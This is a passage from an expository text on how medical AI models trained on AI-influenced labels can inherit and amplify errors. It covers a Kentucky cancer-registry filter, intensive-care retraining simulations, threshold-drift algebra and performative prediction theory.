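Since then, most of the state's reporting facilities have sent their reports unfiltered, and the registry has screened them with a model trained on reports from Seattle. The model was 98.6% accurate on Seattle's reports, but in Kentucky it accepted many reports that were not reportable.

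Reports that pass go to a specialist at the registry, who quickly sorts them into categories such as "Needs Review", "History of Cancer" and "No Cancer". The priority is to keep any report that might describe a cancer. Hands and colleagues turned these categories into two labels, reportable and non-reportable, and used 1,380,533 of the reports to build a Kentucky model.

Hands and colleagues left the reports that the Seattle model had rejected out of their training data, because nobody had checked them. But the test set had to resemble the registry's daily intake, so they added a large sample of the rejected reports to it and counted them all as non-reportable, still without a human check.

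On 418,166 test reports, the Kentucky model had a false-negative rate of 0.3%, meaning it rejected 0.3% of the reports labelled reportable. The Seattle model's rate was 1.0%. The false-positive rate was 9.7% for the Kentucky model and 18.3% for the Seattle model. The table gives the results for each group of reports.

| Test reports | Source of the label | False positives, Seattle | False positives, Kentucky | False negatives, Seattle | False negatives, Kentucky |
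|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a known cancer case | Registry staff | 88.4% | 78.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Not linked to a case | Registry staff | 81.6% | 26.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Rejected by the Seattle model | Seattle model | 1.8% | 4.6% | – | – |
| All | Both | 18.3% | 9.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The Seattle model does better only in the third row, where its own output is the label. By definition, it should have no false positives there. The 1.8% appears because the registry later changed how it extracts text from the laboratories' messages, so the model received slightly different text the second time. If the Kentucky model finds a cancer that the Seattle model missed, the test counts that finding as a false positive.

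The staff-labelled reports have the opposite bias. After November 2023, staff generally saw a non-reportable report from the unfiltered feeds only because the Seattle model had wrongly passed it. Those reports almost automatically count as false positives for the Seattle model, which helps explain why its false-positive rate exceeds 80% in the first two rows. Hands and colleagues acknowledge that the two models are not fully independent, and combined the groups to make the comparison more representative. The combined rate still depends heavily on the share of reports from each group. Rejected reports make up about half of the test set and, judging from the published error rates, about four in five of its non-reportable reports.

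The false-negative rates omit some missed cancers. If the Seattle model rejected a report of a real cancer, the test set counts that report as non-reportable, so neither model's rate includes the miss. Cancers that the older filter withheld are missing altogether. Both filters therefore left the registry with selective labels.

Hands and colleagues also chose how heavily to weight missed cancers against false alarms when training the model, and their choice gave the results above. Without weighting, the false-positive rate was 2.1% and the false-negative rate was 2.4%. If the Kentucky model becomes the registry's filter, this choice will determine which reports staff see, and so which labels are available for the next model. Hands and colleagues plan to continue training on local reports as part of routine updates.

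### Checking the Kentucky labels

To estimate how many labels were wrong, Hands and colleagues drew 600 reports at random from the test set, 300 labelled reportable and 300 labelled non-reportable. In a blinded review, two specialists who had not assigned the original categories read each report in full, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers judged 239 reports (39.8%) reportable, compared with the 300 (50%) labelled reportable.

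The reviewers overturned 62 of the 300 reportable labels but only one of the 300 non-reportable labels. The Kentucky model had also classified 61 of those 62 reports as reportable. None of the 600 reports was in its training data, so it can't have memorised their labels. It had evidently learned the staff's inclusive threshold and applied it to new reports.

The propagation described earlier occurred here in a working registry, but the original errors need not have come from AI. Hands and colleagues attribute label noise to tight deadlines and do not blame the filters. The purpose of the sorting also explains much of the noise. Of the 62 overturned reports, 56 were originally labeled "Needs Review", which a specialist can reasonably choose for a report that turns out to contain no cancer. The reviewers answered a stricter question, whether each report's text alone met the official definition.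 The two reviewers also applied different thresholds, with one finding 247 reportable reports and the other 219.

Whatever the cause, the shared errors make the Kentucky model look better than it is. If the same share of labels is wrong across the whole test set, about 32,000 of the 154,580 reportable labels are wrong, and the model repeats nearly all of those errors. Its false-positive rate would then be about 19% by the reviewers' standard, twice the recorded 9.7%. The nevus at 60 had the same effect in the five-lesion example.

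The review was more reassuring about the reports that the Seattle model had rejected. They made up 243 of the 300 reports labelled non-reportable, and the reviewers overturned none of them. But even when a random sample of 243 contains no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. That rate would mean about 2,600 missed reports among the roughly 209,000 rejected in the test set, compared with the 478 that the Kentucky model officially missed.

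Hands and colleagues also read small samples of the cases in which the Kentucky model and the labels disagreed. They found no reportable finding in 26 of 30 recorded false negatives, so the model was probably right and the label wrong in those 26. Of 30 recorded false positives, nine contained a reportable finding. Ten of these 30 came from the rejected reports, but Hands and colleagues do not say how many of the nine were among them. The samples are too small to give reliable rates, but they suggest that a registry could find many of its label errors by re-reading the reports on which a model and a label disagree. This would miss errors that the two share, such as the 61 in the larger review.

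The recorded misses were concentrated in rare cancers. Among reports linked to a known case, the Kentucky model missed 0.01% of those for breast cancer and 0.05% for lung cancer, while its highest miss rates were for sites such as the tongue and gum. If the registry uses the model as its filter, reports of rare cancers are the most likely to be missing from the next training set, which would then have even fewer examples of them.

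### Labels from older software

Developers have long used software to label large archives, because having experts do it by hand is too slow and expensive. *Empowering study of breast cancer data with application of artificial intelligence technology* describes a model that extracts from breast pathology reports whether there was cancer in the left breast, the right, both or neither. Developers can then use the results as mammogram labels to train an image model. The researchers had 9,787 reports from the University of California, San Francisco, and experts labelled 3,099 outcomes by hand.

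Developers of chest X-ray models have used software to extract labels from radiologists' reports. This step can introduce errors even when the radiologist was right. If the software reads "the pneumonia has cleared" as pneumonia, the training set pairs an X-ray without pneumonia with the label "pneumonia", and an image model learns from that pair. A second text-reading program trained on the first program's labels may repeat the same misreading.

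Computers have long written diagnoses for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Many ECG machines print an interpretation, which a doctor may confirm, edit or leave unchecked. If an archive keeps only the final text, its users cannot tell whether a doctor read the ECG independently or approved the printout at a glance.

PTB-XL, a public collection of ECGs from Germany, illustrates how information about label quality can get lost even after a dataset's creators have preserved it. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, released 21,837 recordings annotated by "up to two cardiologists". The dataset comes in ten parts. *Convolutional neural network (CNN)-enabled electrocardiogram (ECG) analysis* uses the first eight for training and the last two for validation and testing, explaining that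 the last two contain only recordings that at least one cardiologist validated. *ECG-image-database* likewise mentions human validation only for those two parts.

The arrangement protects testing more than training. A model may learn unchecked labels from the first eight parts, but researchers at least evaluate it against validated ones. That is better than in Kentucky, where a model produced about half of the test labels and no human checked them.

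Some later users of PTB-XL describe all its labels as if they were equally reliable. *Evaluating the feasibility of 12-lead electrocardiogram reconstruction from limited leads* states that expert cardiologists labelled each record, and *GenECG* that two cardiologists annotated the dataset. Anyone relying on those descriptions would have no reason to treat the first eight parts differently from the last two. The recordings date from 1989 to 1996, so if a machine's misreading went unchecked, models could still be learning it thirty years later.

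## How retraining moves a model's threshold

The Kentucky registry's new model learned the inclusive threshold of the staff who had labelled its training reports. A diagnostic model trained on AI-assisted diagnoses could likewise learn a threshold that an earlier model helped set. That threshold might settle after a few generations, or it might keep moving with every retraining. Simple algebra shows which conditions lead to each outcome. The other evidence comes from simulations, most of which use deaths in intensive care as labels.

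### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each lesion has a severity, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and severities follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Clinicians working alone diagnose melanoma when the severity exceeds a threshold h of 1, as it does for 15.9% of lesions. The model in generation t has a threshold of θₜ. As before, w is the weight that clinicians give the model, so their recorded diagnoses follow a threshold of (1 − w)h + wθₜ.

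A developer trains the next model on those records. If the new model reproduced them exactly, its threshold would equal the recorded one. But suppose the developer wants to miss fewer cancers, and sets every new model lower than its training labels by an amount b:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − w)h + wθₜ − b

Suppose w is 0.5, b is 0.2, and the first model starts at the clinicians' threshold of 1. The recorded threshold is then also 1, and the developer sets the second model's threshold at 0.8. With that model in use, the recorded threshold falls to 0.9, halfway between the clinicians' 1 and the model's 0.8, so the third model's threshold is 0.7.

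| Generation | Model's threshold | Model calls positive | Recorded threshold | Recorded as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 15.9% | 1.00 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 21.2% | 0.90 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 24.2% | 0.85 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 25.8% | 0.825 | 20.5% |
| Limit | 0.60 | 27.4% | 0.80 | 21.2% |

Each step is half the size of the one before, so the threshold approaches a resting point. Retraining leaves the threshold unchanged there, which means that θ = (1 − w)h + wθ − b. Solving for θ gives:

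θ = h − b/(1 − w)

In the example, the model's threshold is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. The developer wanted it to be 0.2 below the clinicians' threshold, but it ended up 0.4 below because each subtraction was made from a threshold that already included part of the earlier ones. Meanwhile, the recorded melanoma rate has risen by a third without any change in the patients.

The threshold's resting point depends heavily on the weight w. At w = 0.25, the model would end up calling 23.2% of lesions melanoma. At w = 0.9, that share would approach 84.1%, but slowly, reaching about 43% after five retrainings. At w = 1, the threshold never settles and falls by 0.2 with each retraining, so after five retrainings the model calls half of all lesions melanoma.

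Without the subtraction (b = 0), an error in the first model's threshold doesn't grow. After t retrainings, it equals the original error times wᵗ. At a weight of 0.5, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. If clinicians copy the model every time, w is 1 and the error stays at its original size. In this example, contaminated labels propagate an existing error, but the error compounds only if something adds to it at every retraining.

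*Data Feedback Loops* proves a limit of the same form for a more general case. Suppose that in each round people label m new cases and the current model labels n, and that training adds at most δ to the bias already in the data. The model's bias never exceeds δ(m + n)/m, no matter how many rounds follow. The human share of the new labels, m/(m + n), corresponds to 1 − w. If people produce half the new labels, the limit is 2δ, and if they produce a tenth, it is 10δ. The worked example likewise gives 2b at a weight of 0.5 and 10b at 0.9.

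### When the clinicians' threshold moves too

So far h, the clinicians' own threshold, has stayed at 1, which keeps pulling the recorded diagnoses back toward that value. The experiments with faces and colonoscopy don't show whether clinicians' thresholds would follow a model's over the years. If they did, the model's threshold would no longer have a resting point.

Suppose that in each generation the clinicians' threshold h moves towards the model's by a fraction k of the gap g between them. The clinicians' next threshold is then h − kg and the model's is h − wg − b, so the next gap is (w − k)g + b. The gap settles at b/(1 − w + k). Because it never closes, the clinicians' threshold falls by k times the gap in every generation, and the model's falls with it.

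With k at 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the gap settles at 0.33 and both thresholds eventually fall by 0.033 per generation. After 10 retrainings the model classifies 34.9% of lesions as positive, above its old limit of 27.4%, and after 20 it classifies 47.8% as positive. By then clinicians working alone would diagnose melanoma in 34.9% of lesions, the same share as the model ten generations earlier. A hospital that compared the clinicians with the model every year would find nearly the same gap each time and could easily conclude that neither was changing.

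A bad first model would permanently shift the clinicians' threshold, even without a push from the developer (b = 0). If the clinicians start at 1 and the model at 0.4, the two thresholds meet at 0.9 and stay there.

### What the formula leaves out

Real lesions vary in many ways, but the formula places them on a single scale of severity. It also assumes that each model learns only from the latest generation's records, though most developers would keep at least some older labels. It gives the AI's flags the same weight as the absence of a flag, but the NHS readers weighted the two differently. Finally, it assumes that the patients stay the same and that the developer never notices the drift, and so never stops subtracting b.

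A less obvious assumption is that clinicians accept the model's flags on more severe lesions and reject them on milder ones. They might instead accept some flags and reject others on lesions that look alike. *Data Feedback Loops* illustrates the possible result with photographs of women who might be doctors or nurses. If the doctors and nurses look the same in the photographs and twice as many are labeled "nurse" as "doctor", a classifier that always picks the more likely label will label every woman a nurse. A classifier that assigned labels at random in the original proportions would leave the bias unchanged.

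Suppose a model wrongly flags a group of indistinguishable nevi as melanoma, and clinicians accept 60% of the flags. A later model that is trained on those labels and picks the more likely one will call all of the nevi melanoma. If clinicians had accepted 40%, it would call none of them melanoma. So when clinicians accept only some of a model's errors, the next model can repeat all of them or none, depending on the share accepted in each group and on how it turns uncertain labels into decisions.

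*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) drops most of these assumptions and follows the whole distribution of a model's errors through repeated training. The paper describes two extremes, one in which the errors spread out without limit and one in which they shrink to zero because the data have come to match the predictions. The second resembles the example with w at 1 and b at zero, where the model agrees perfectly with its own records whatever its threshold. The paper tests its theory only on synthetic data.

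### Simulations on intensive care records

In their 2020 simulation, Adam and colleagues ran the loop on the records of real patients. They used 31,269 stays in intensive care at a Boston hospital, taken from a research database called MIMIC-IV. About 10% of the patients died. The models predicted death from 47 features, such as heart rate and blood test results, and the simulation updated them as follows:

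1. The current model makes a prediction for each patient in a new batch.
2. If it predicts death for a patient who survived, a weighted coin toss decides whether the label changes to "died". The probability of a change is the trust level, which represents how often clinicians follow the model.
3. All other labels stay as they were.
4. The program updates the model on the batch and resets its threshold to produce a chosen false-positive rate, such as 20%, on the recorded labels.

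The changed labels represent deaths that the prediction caused, as in Challen and colleagues' palliative-care example. When the model fails to predict a death in this simulation, the label stays the same, because the patient receives treatment and dies anyway. Adam and colleagues tested the models on separate patients whose labels never changed.

With full trust, the false-positive rate of a logistic regression (a simple model that adds up weighted features) rose with each update while the AUC remained stable, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem. The patients stayed in roughly the same order of risk, but the boundary between the two predictions shifted, and the model wrongly predicted death for more and more survivors.

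Resetting the threshold couldn't prevent this, because the program measured the false-positive rate against labels that already contained the model's errors. In a simplified calculation, a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients who would survive, and all 200 enter the records as deaths. To flag 20% of the 800 recorded survivors, the next model has to flag another 160, so it flags 360 of 1,000 similar patients. Its successor flags 488. The rate measured on the recorded labels is 20% every time. This is the push that b represents in the worked example, but here a routine procedure produces it unintentionally. In the actual simulation, the original labels stayed in the training data and would have slowed the growth.

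Adam and colleagues found that keeping the threshold fixed made the effect stronger, presumably because the changed labels taught the model to give similar patients higher scores.

The AUC also got worse when Adam and colleagues kept the patients in order of admission and used random forests, which combine many decision trees. Without the feedback loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only on data from 1996 and 1997, but with the loop, the model that was never updated did better. Hospitals in that situation would have to choose between a model that goes out of date and one that is retrained on its own errors.

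How quickly the false-positive rate rose also depended on the data used in each update. It rose fastest when the model learned only from the latest batch, and slowest when it learned from all the data, including the original training set. Retraining on the past year alone was among the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for hospitals whose record systems change. Advice that works for uncontaminated data can therefore be harmful once a feedback loop exists.

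Trust levels between 0.5 and 0.9 slowed the rise compared with full trust. Adam and colleagues also let trust fall as the model's false-positive rate rose, which helped with one type of model but not with random forests. The simulated clinicians judged the model by its errors on the original training set. As the forests' threshold rose to compensate for higher scores, those errors became rarer, so trust increased when it should have decreased. Real clinicians would have even less information for judging a model, because they rarely have uncontaminated cases to check it against.

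In one experiment on simple synthetic data, the model got worse and then recovered. Correct labels kept accumulating alongside the wrong ones, and the pattern was easy enough that the model eventually learned it despite the wrong labels.

### Design choices that change the drift

Two years later, Adam and colleagues studied which choices by developers make the loop stronger. They wrote the labelling rule as a formula. If y is the true label and ŷ the recorded one, with 1 for death and 0 for survival:

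ŷ = 1 if y = 1, or if the model predicts 1 and z = 1; otherwise ŷ = 0

Here z is a random binary variable that equals 1 with probability p, which corresponds to the earlier trust level. Adam and colleagues mostly set p to 1, which they call a worst case, where the model decides alone and every false alarm becomes a label. They trained neural networks and a logistic regression on patients admitted from 1996 to 1998, updated them yearly, and tested each version on the following year's patients.

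Adam and colleagues first examined the choice of threshold. A developer might pick the threshold with the best F1 score, which gave an initial false-positive rate of 0.19 on the intensive care data. They instead chose, among thresholds with an acceptable F1 score, the one with the fewest false positives, which gave a rate of 0.09. After 2002, the models with the lower rate had a better AUC on average. For the largest network, they also had a better F1 score by the end, although the other threshold had been chosen to maximise it.

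No false-positive rate is safe for every task, because the share of labels it makes wrong depends on how many cases are negative. If 99% of cases are negative, a false-positive rate of 1% makes nearly 1% of all labels wrong. If only 1% are negative, the same rate makes one label in 10,000 wrong. Screening for a rare cancer is much closer to the first situation.

Complex models deteriorated more than simple ones, at least when there were many false positives. At an initial false positive rate of 0.1, network depth made no clear difference. At 0.2, deeper networks deteriorated faster, and logistic regression deteriorated least. Without the feedback loop, the deepest network beat logistic regression once it had enough data, so the flexibility that helps a model learn real patterns also helps it learn its own errors. Standard techniques for limiting a network's flexibility during training reduced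 the deterioration considerably.

Many small updates did no more harm than a few large ones when the training set kept all its old data, but they were clearly worse when it kept only a moving window of recent cases. This is because old clean labels dilute the errors in new ones. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 clean labels and adds 20,000 new ones, of which 6% are wrong. If the training set keeps everything, wrong labels make up 3% of it after half the new cases are added and 4% at the end. With a moving window, the clean labels eventually drop out and the share reaches 6%.

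In the result most useful for diagnosis, Adam and colleagues compared two ways of halving the number of errors that become labels. The first was to raise the threshold, which cut the false-positive rate from 0.2 to 0.1. The second was to keep the rate at 0.2 and set p to 0.5, as though someone had corrected half the errors at random. Both methods initially let through about the same number of wrong labels, but the model deteriorated considerably less with random correction.

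Raising the threshold and correcting labels at random leave different errors. Suppose the model wrongly flags 20 survivors, who are then labeled "died". Raising the threshold removes the 10 flags with the lowest scores but leaves the 10 with the highest, so the next model's training data has no high-scoring patients labeled as survivors. Random correction leaves some correct labels at every score, including the highest, and these contradict the wrong ones. For pathologists, this suggests that reviewing a random sample of all flagged lesions may protect the next model better than reviewing only the doubtful ones near the threshold.

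### Finding the wrong labels

Adam and colleagues also looked for ways to detect the loop and remove its effects. Their 2020 paper's test compares, before and after deployment, the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. This share rises if false alarms are being recorded as deaths. For a model with an initial false-positive rate of 5% that had been trained on only 100 patients, the test needed 40 new patients to detect the loop, by which time the rate had reached 25%. With 1,000 training patients, it needed 440 new patients, but the rate had hardly changed.

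This test would be hard to interpret in diagnosis, because agreement between the model and the records would also rise if clinicians took good advice. The test could show that the model influences clinicians, but not whether it misleads them.

The 2020 paper compares three simple rules for removing wrong labels. The most drastic, discarding every new case that the model had predicted to be positive, worked best and came close to an ideal method given exact information about which labels were wrong. Randomly discarding positive labels until their share returned to its original level worked nearly as well. The third rule, discarding the positive predictions with the lowest confidence scores, did worse than random removal.

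The 2022 paper added methods that other researchers designed for mislabelled data. The table shows their results with a large network and an initial false-positive rate of 0.2, except for the last row, which reports a separate test on income and credit data.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discard positive predictions | Removes every new case that the model called positive | Best on intensive care data |
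| Reweighting | Reduces the influence of cases that conflict with a clean validation set | Second best, but harmful when there was no loop |
| Hausman rescaling | Adjusts training for the model's known false-positive rate | Third, at little computing cost; weaker on income data |
| Discard low-confidence positives | Removes cases just above the threshold | Some benefit |
| Leave-one-out and Data Shapley | Estimate how much each case helps or harms the model | Poor at finding errors that the model had caused |

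The methods in the last row could find randomly mislabelled cases in the income data, but they did much worse when the model had caused the errors. On the credit data, none of the methods Adam and colleagues tried found such errors more often than chance. A random error tends to stand out because the case looks unlike others with the same label. The model's false positives are harder to find because the model labelled them positive for looking like true positives.

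The best-performing rule, which discards positive predictions, has a serious drawback in diagnosis. An archive that discarded every lesion the model flagged would lose most of its new melanomas and keep only the ones the model had missed. Adam and colleagues also noticed that the rule improved the AUC on their data even without a feedback loop, so part of its success may not come from removing contaminated labels.

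### From deaths to diagnoses

In the scenario behind these simulations, a wrong prediction leads to a patient's death. The death is recorded correctly, but nobody can find out whether the patient would have lived with treatment. By contrast, a wrongly accepted flag on a nevus affects only the record, which someone could still correct by re-reading the slide.

The labelling rule fits the pathologist's case rather well. It changes the label but not the patient's features, and compares later models with the original answer. The label doesn't have to be a death. If clinicians accepted most false flags and developers retrained on the result, a diagnostic model's false-positive rate could plausibly also rise while its AUC stayed stable.

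The size of the effect is uncertain. In the 2020 simulation, 10% of patients died and the false-positive rate was 20%, which meant 180 false alarms for every 100 actual deaths. With full trust in the model, the first update batch would contain nearly three times as many recorded deaths as actual deaths. But in the experiments on wrong advice, even the most compliant readers switched to the AI's answer in only about 60% of cases. Expert review can also correct a diagnosis later, and Adam and colleagues accept in their 2022 paper that this would reduce the amplification where the cost of review is reasonable.

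The direction of the drift is even less certain. In the simulations, only false positives could become labels, but a pathologist can also agree with a model that fails to flag a real melanoma, as the NHS readers did with some breast cancers. The archive then records the melanoma as a nevus, which pushes the next model's threshold up. A developer under pressure to cut false alarms would set b below zero. The threshold would then settle above the clinicians' own, and more cancers would be missed.

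Retraining can also make a model underestimate risk, even in intensive care. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated a model whose correct warnings lead to treatment that prevents deaths. They set thresholds to catch 90% of deaths. When 5% of the correct warnings prevented a death, a single retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Performance then roughly stabilised, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. The simulation also included a small number of patients who died from neglect after the model had correctly classed them as likely to survive, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline.

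### Successive versions of real software

No published study appears to have followed a diagnostic model through several generations and traced a shift in its threshold to labels that earlier versions influenced. A silent trial, in which a model runs without clinicians seeing its output, can't supply this evidence because the model can't affect the labels. Researchers would have to compare versions that hospitals had used in patient care and know where each version's training labels came from.

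Some comparisons between versions show large shifts. *CAD4TB software updates* tested three versions of a program that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Their AUCs did not differ significantly, but the same cut-off gave very different results across versions.

| Version | AUC | Sensitivity at a cut-off of 40 | Specificity at a cut-off of 40 | Cut-off closest to a radiologist's sensitivity |
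|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 40 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 47 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 20 |

A clinic that kept its cut-off at 40 would have sent many more healthy people for further tests after the first update, and missed many more cases of tuberculosis after the second. The AUC does not reflect this change in who tests positive. However, the change is poor evidence for the feedback loop, because the shift reversed direction between updates, while a constant push would have moved it the same way both times. Changes in how the software converts its findings into scores could produce the same pattern, and nothing in the comparison connects the shift to AI-influenced labels.

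Newer versions can also be better. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new versions of CAD4TB and of a competing product, qXR, on 12,890 X-rays. Both new versions had a significantly higher AUC. This result would be evidence against the feedback loop only if the newer versions had been trained on diagnoses made with the older ones.

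A model's threshold may need adjusting even when the model hasn't changed. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran one version of Google's mammography system at 12 sites and found that the incoming data differed enough from the earlier data to require a new threshold. Clinicians' decisions did not depend on the system during this phase, so feedback from its output can't have caused this difference.

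Research on retraining is scarce. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* cites only one earlier study that compared successive versions of a mammography model, although manufacturers update such products regularly. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, which takes its examples from eye care, argues that academic researchers lack a systematic science of retraining and favour building new models over maintaining old ones.

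The closest real cases come from outside diagnosis. Adam and colleagues cite an analysis which found that Zillow's automated house valuations amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices when the estimates were too high. Scottish health services use a model called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions, and its fourth version was developed to replace the third. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* warns of possible "performative prediction" effects, because general practitioners could already see the third version's scores and might act on them.

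## Performative prediction and whether retraining settles

The term "performative" in the SPARRA warning comes from machine-learning theory. A prediction is performative if it changes the data on which developers later train or judge the predictor. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalised this idea and proved that repeated retraining settles under certain conditions. They proved this for idealised models and illustrated it with simulated loan applicants, not patients.

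Economists had already asked whether a forecast can stay accurate once it is published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that people's reactions would invalidate any influential economic forecast. In 1954, three scholars showed that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after publication. For example, if a poll predicting 40% support for a candidate leads to 46%, and one predicting 60% leads to 54%, then some prediction in between, perhaps 50%, will match the result it causes.

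### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and labels that arises when people use that model. For the mole archive, D(θ) is the mix of slides and diagnoses that pathologists would record while seeing that model's flags, so a different model would produce a different archive from the same patients.

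A model's performative risk is its average loss, or error, on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on D(θ)

Retraining, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation, fits each new model to the data that the current one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A performatively stable model is one that this step leaves unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all.

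Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the prediction. With illustrative numbers, the chance of heads might be 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A model built without accounting for this effect predicts 70%, but using that prediction raises the chance to 74%. Repeated retraining moves the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, until it settles at 75%.

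| Model | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance with the model in use | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's prediction is more than six points too high, yet its error is the lowest because the high prediction makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as distinct from learning. If "heads" stands for a melanoma diagnosis entered in the archive, a model's measured error can fall just because pathologists follow its predictions.

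### Conditions for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models differ by 1, their data differ by at most ε, measured as the average distance that cases would have to move to turn one set into the other.
- The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters, so a small change in the data cannot pull training sharply in a new direction.
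- The strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upward, like the sides of a bowl. It ensures that there is a single best model for any given data.

A change of 1 in the deployed model moves the data by up to ε, and the new data move the next model by up to εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model:

distance after t retrainings ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × initial distance

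If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. Hospital deaths could follow a similar cycle if retraining repeatedly removed and restored the warnings that prevent them.

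In the threshold recursion, the weight w is the contraction factor. Moving the model's threshold by 1 moves the recorded threshold by w, so ε equals w. If the developer chooses the next threshold by minimising its squared distance from the recorded threshold minus b, then β and γ are equal and cancel. Retraining therefore converges when w is below 1. The distance to the resting point falls below a tenth of its initial value after four retrainings when w is 0.5, and after 22 when w is 0.9.

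Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that the basic framework assumes the data depend only on the current model, not on earlier ones. An archive that keeps old labels does not fit this assumption, and neither do clinicians whose own threshold drifts towards the model's. If the clinicians' threshold drifts, a weight below 1 no longer guarantees that the model's threshold settles.

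### Why a stable model can be wrong

Convergence is not evidence that a model diagnoses patients correctly. In the worked example, the point where the model settles depends on the clinicians' threshold, the developer's adjustment and the weight, but not on which lesions are dangerous. The model would settle in the same place even if better evidence showed that the correct threshold was 1.3 or 0.9.

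Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while such a model is in use don't contradict it. A hospital could check for stability by retraining on its latest records and seeing whether the model changed. The model in the worked example would pass this check, although it classifies far more lesions as melanoma than clinicians working alone would. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is much harder to establish, because it requires comparing all possible models, each on the data it would produce.

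Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data responds too sharply to changes. This is less reassuring for diagnosis, because each kind of model is judged against records it influenced. If clinicians always copied the model and the developer made no adjustment, every model would be both stable and optimal, however poor its diagnoses.

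### Changed patients and changed records

Some predictions change what happens to the patient, an effect researchers call outcome performativity. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts self-fulfilling predictions of death, as in the palliative-care example, with predictions of hospital readmission. A correct readmission warning can look wrong because it prompts follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

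When a prediction changes the patient's condition, the true risk of death depends partly on the model in use, so retraining has no fixed target. When it changes only the record, as a flag on a stored slide does, the correct diagnoses stay the same. A model's true error is then its average error against those correct diagnoses, but retraining minimises its error against the recorded ones.

The archive alone can't reveal the model's true error. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 lesions, and pathologists record melanoma for exactly those 200. All 200 may be melanomas by the reference standard, or only 150 may be, and the pathologists accepted 50 false flags. The archive and the measured accuracy would be the same in both cases, and collecting more records in the same way wouldn't distinguish them.

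*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) identifies a related gap in the original framework, which has no case in which nobody uses a model and so can't define the effect of introducing one. For a diagnostic archive, the missing case is the diagnosis the pathologist would have made unaided.

### Estimating feedback from successive models

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) treats the average outcome as the sum of a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, and the model's prediction multiplied by a feedback coefficient. The threshold recursion has the same form, with w as the coefficient. Hardt proves that retraining with a suitable penalty on large predictions converges to a multiple of the signal, even if feedback is strong and the signal is weak. If clicks on a website depend 90% on where the site displays an item and 10%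 on the item's quality, he expects retraining to eventually settle on quality.

In diagnosis, the closest equivalent to a stable signal is the judgement pathologists would make unaided, including any errors they share. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of cases but not the absolute numbers. A yes-or-no diagnosis, however, depends on where the cut-off lies. Hardt's conclusion agrees with the intensive care simulations in which the AUC stayed stable while the false-positive rate rose.

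Even the ranking of lesion types may change if clinicians rely on the model more for some lesions than for others, which Hardt's equations allow for. Suppose pathologists working alone would diagnose melanoma in 30% of type A lesions and 25% of type B, and the developer adds 5 percentage points to the model's estimates at every retraining. If clinicians give the model a weight of 0.5 for type A and 0.8 for type B, its estimates settle at 40% and 50%, which reverses the order.

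Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback by comparing three successive models. In the worked example, the thresholds were 1.00, 0.80 and 0.70. The second change is half the first, so w is 0.5. A developer who knows that b is 0.2 can then calculate that the clinicians' own threshold is 1, without asking anyone to read a slide unaided.

In practice, the developer would need three versions of a model that clinicians had used, each trained in the same way on records made with its predecessor, and would have to compare all three on a fixed set of cases. The method also fails if the signal or the feedback changes over time. If the clinicians' own threshold fell from 1 to 0.9 before the third model, for reasons unrelated to AI, that model's threshold would be 0.65 and the estimate of w would be 0.75. Such drift is plausible, given how differently the Massachusetts pathologists diagnosed lesions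 from 20 years earlier.

### From a pilot hospital to the rest

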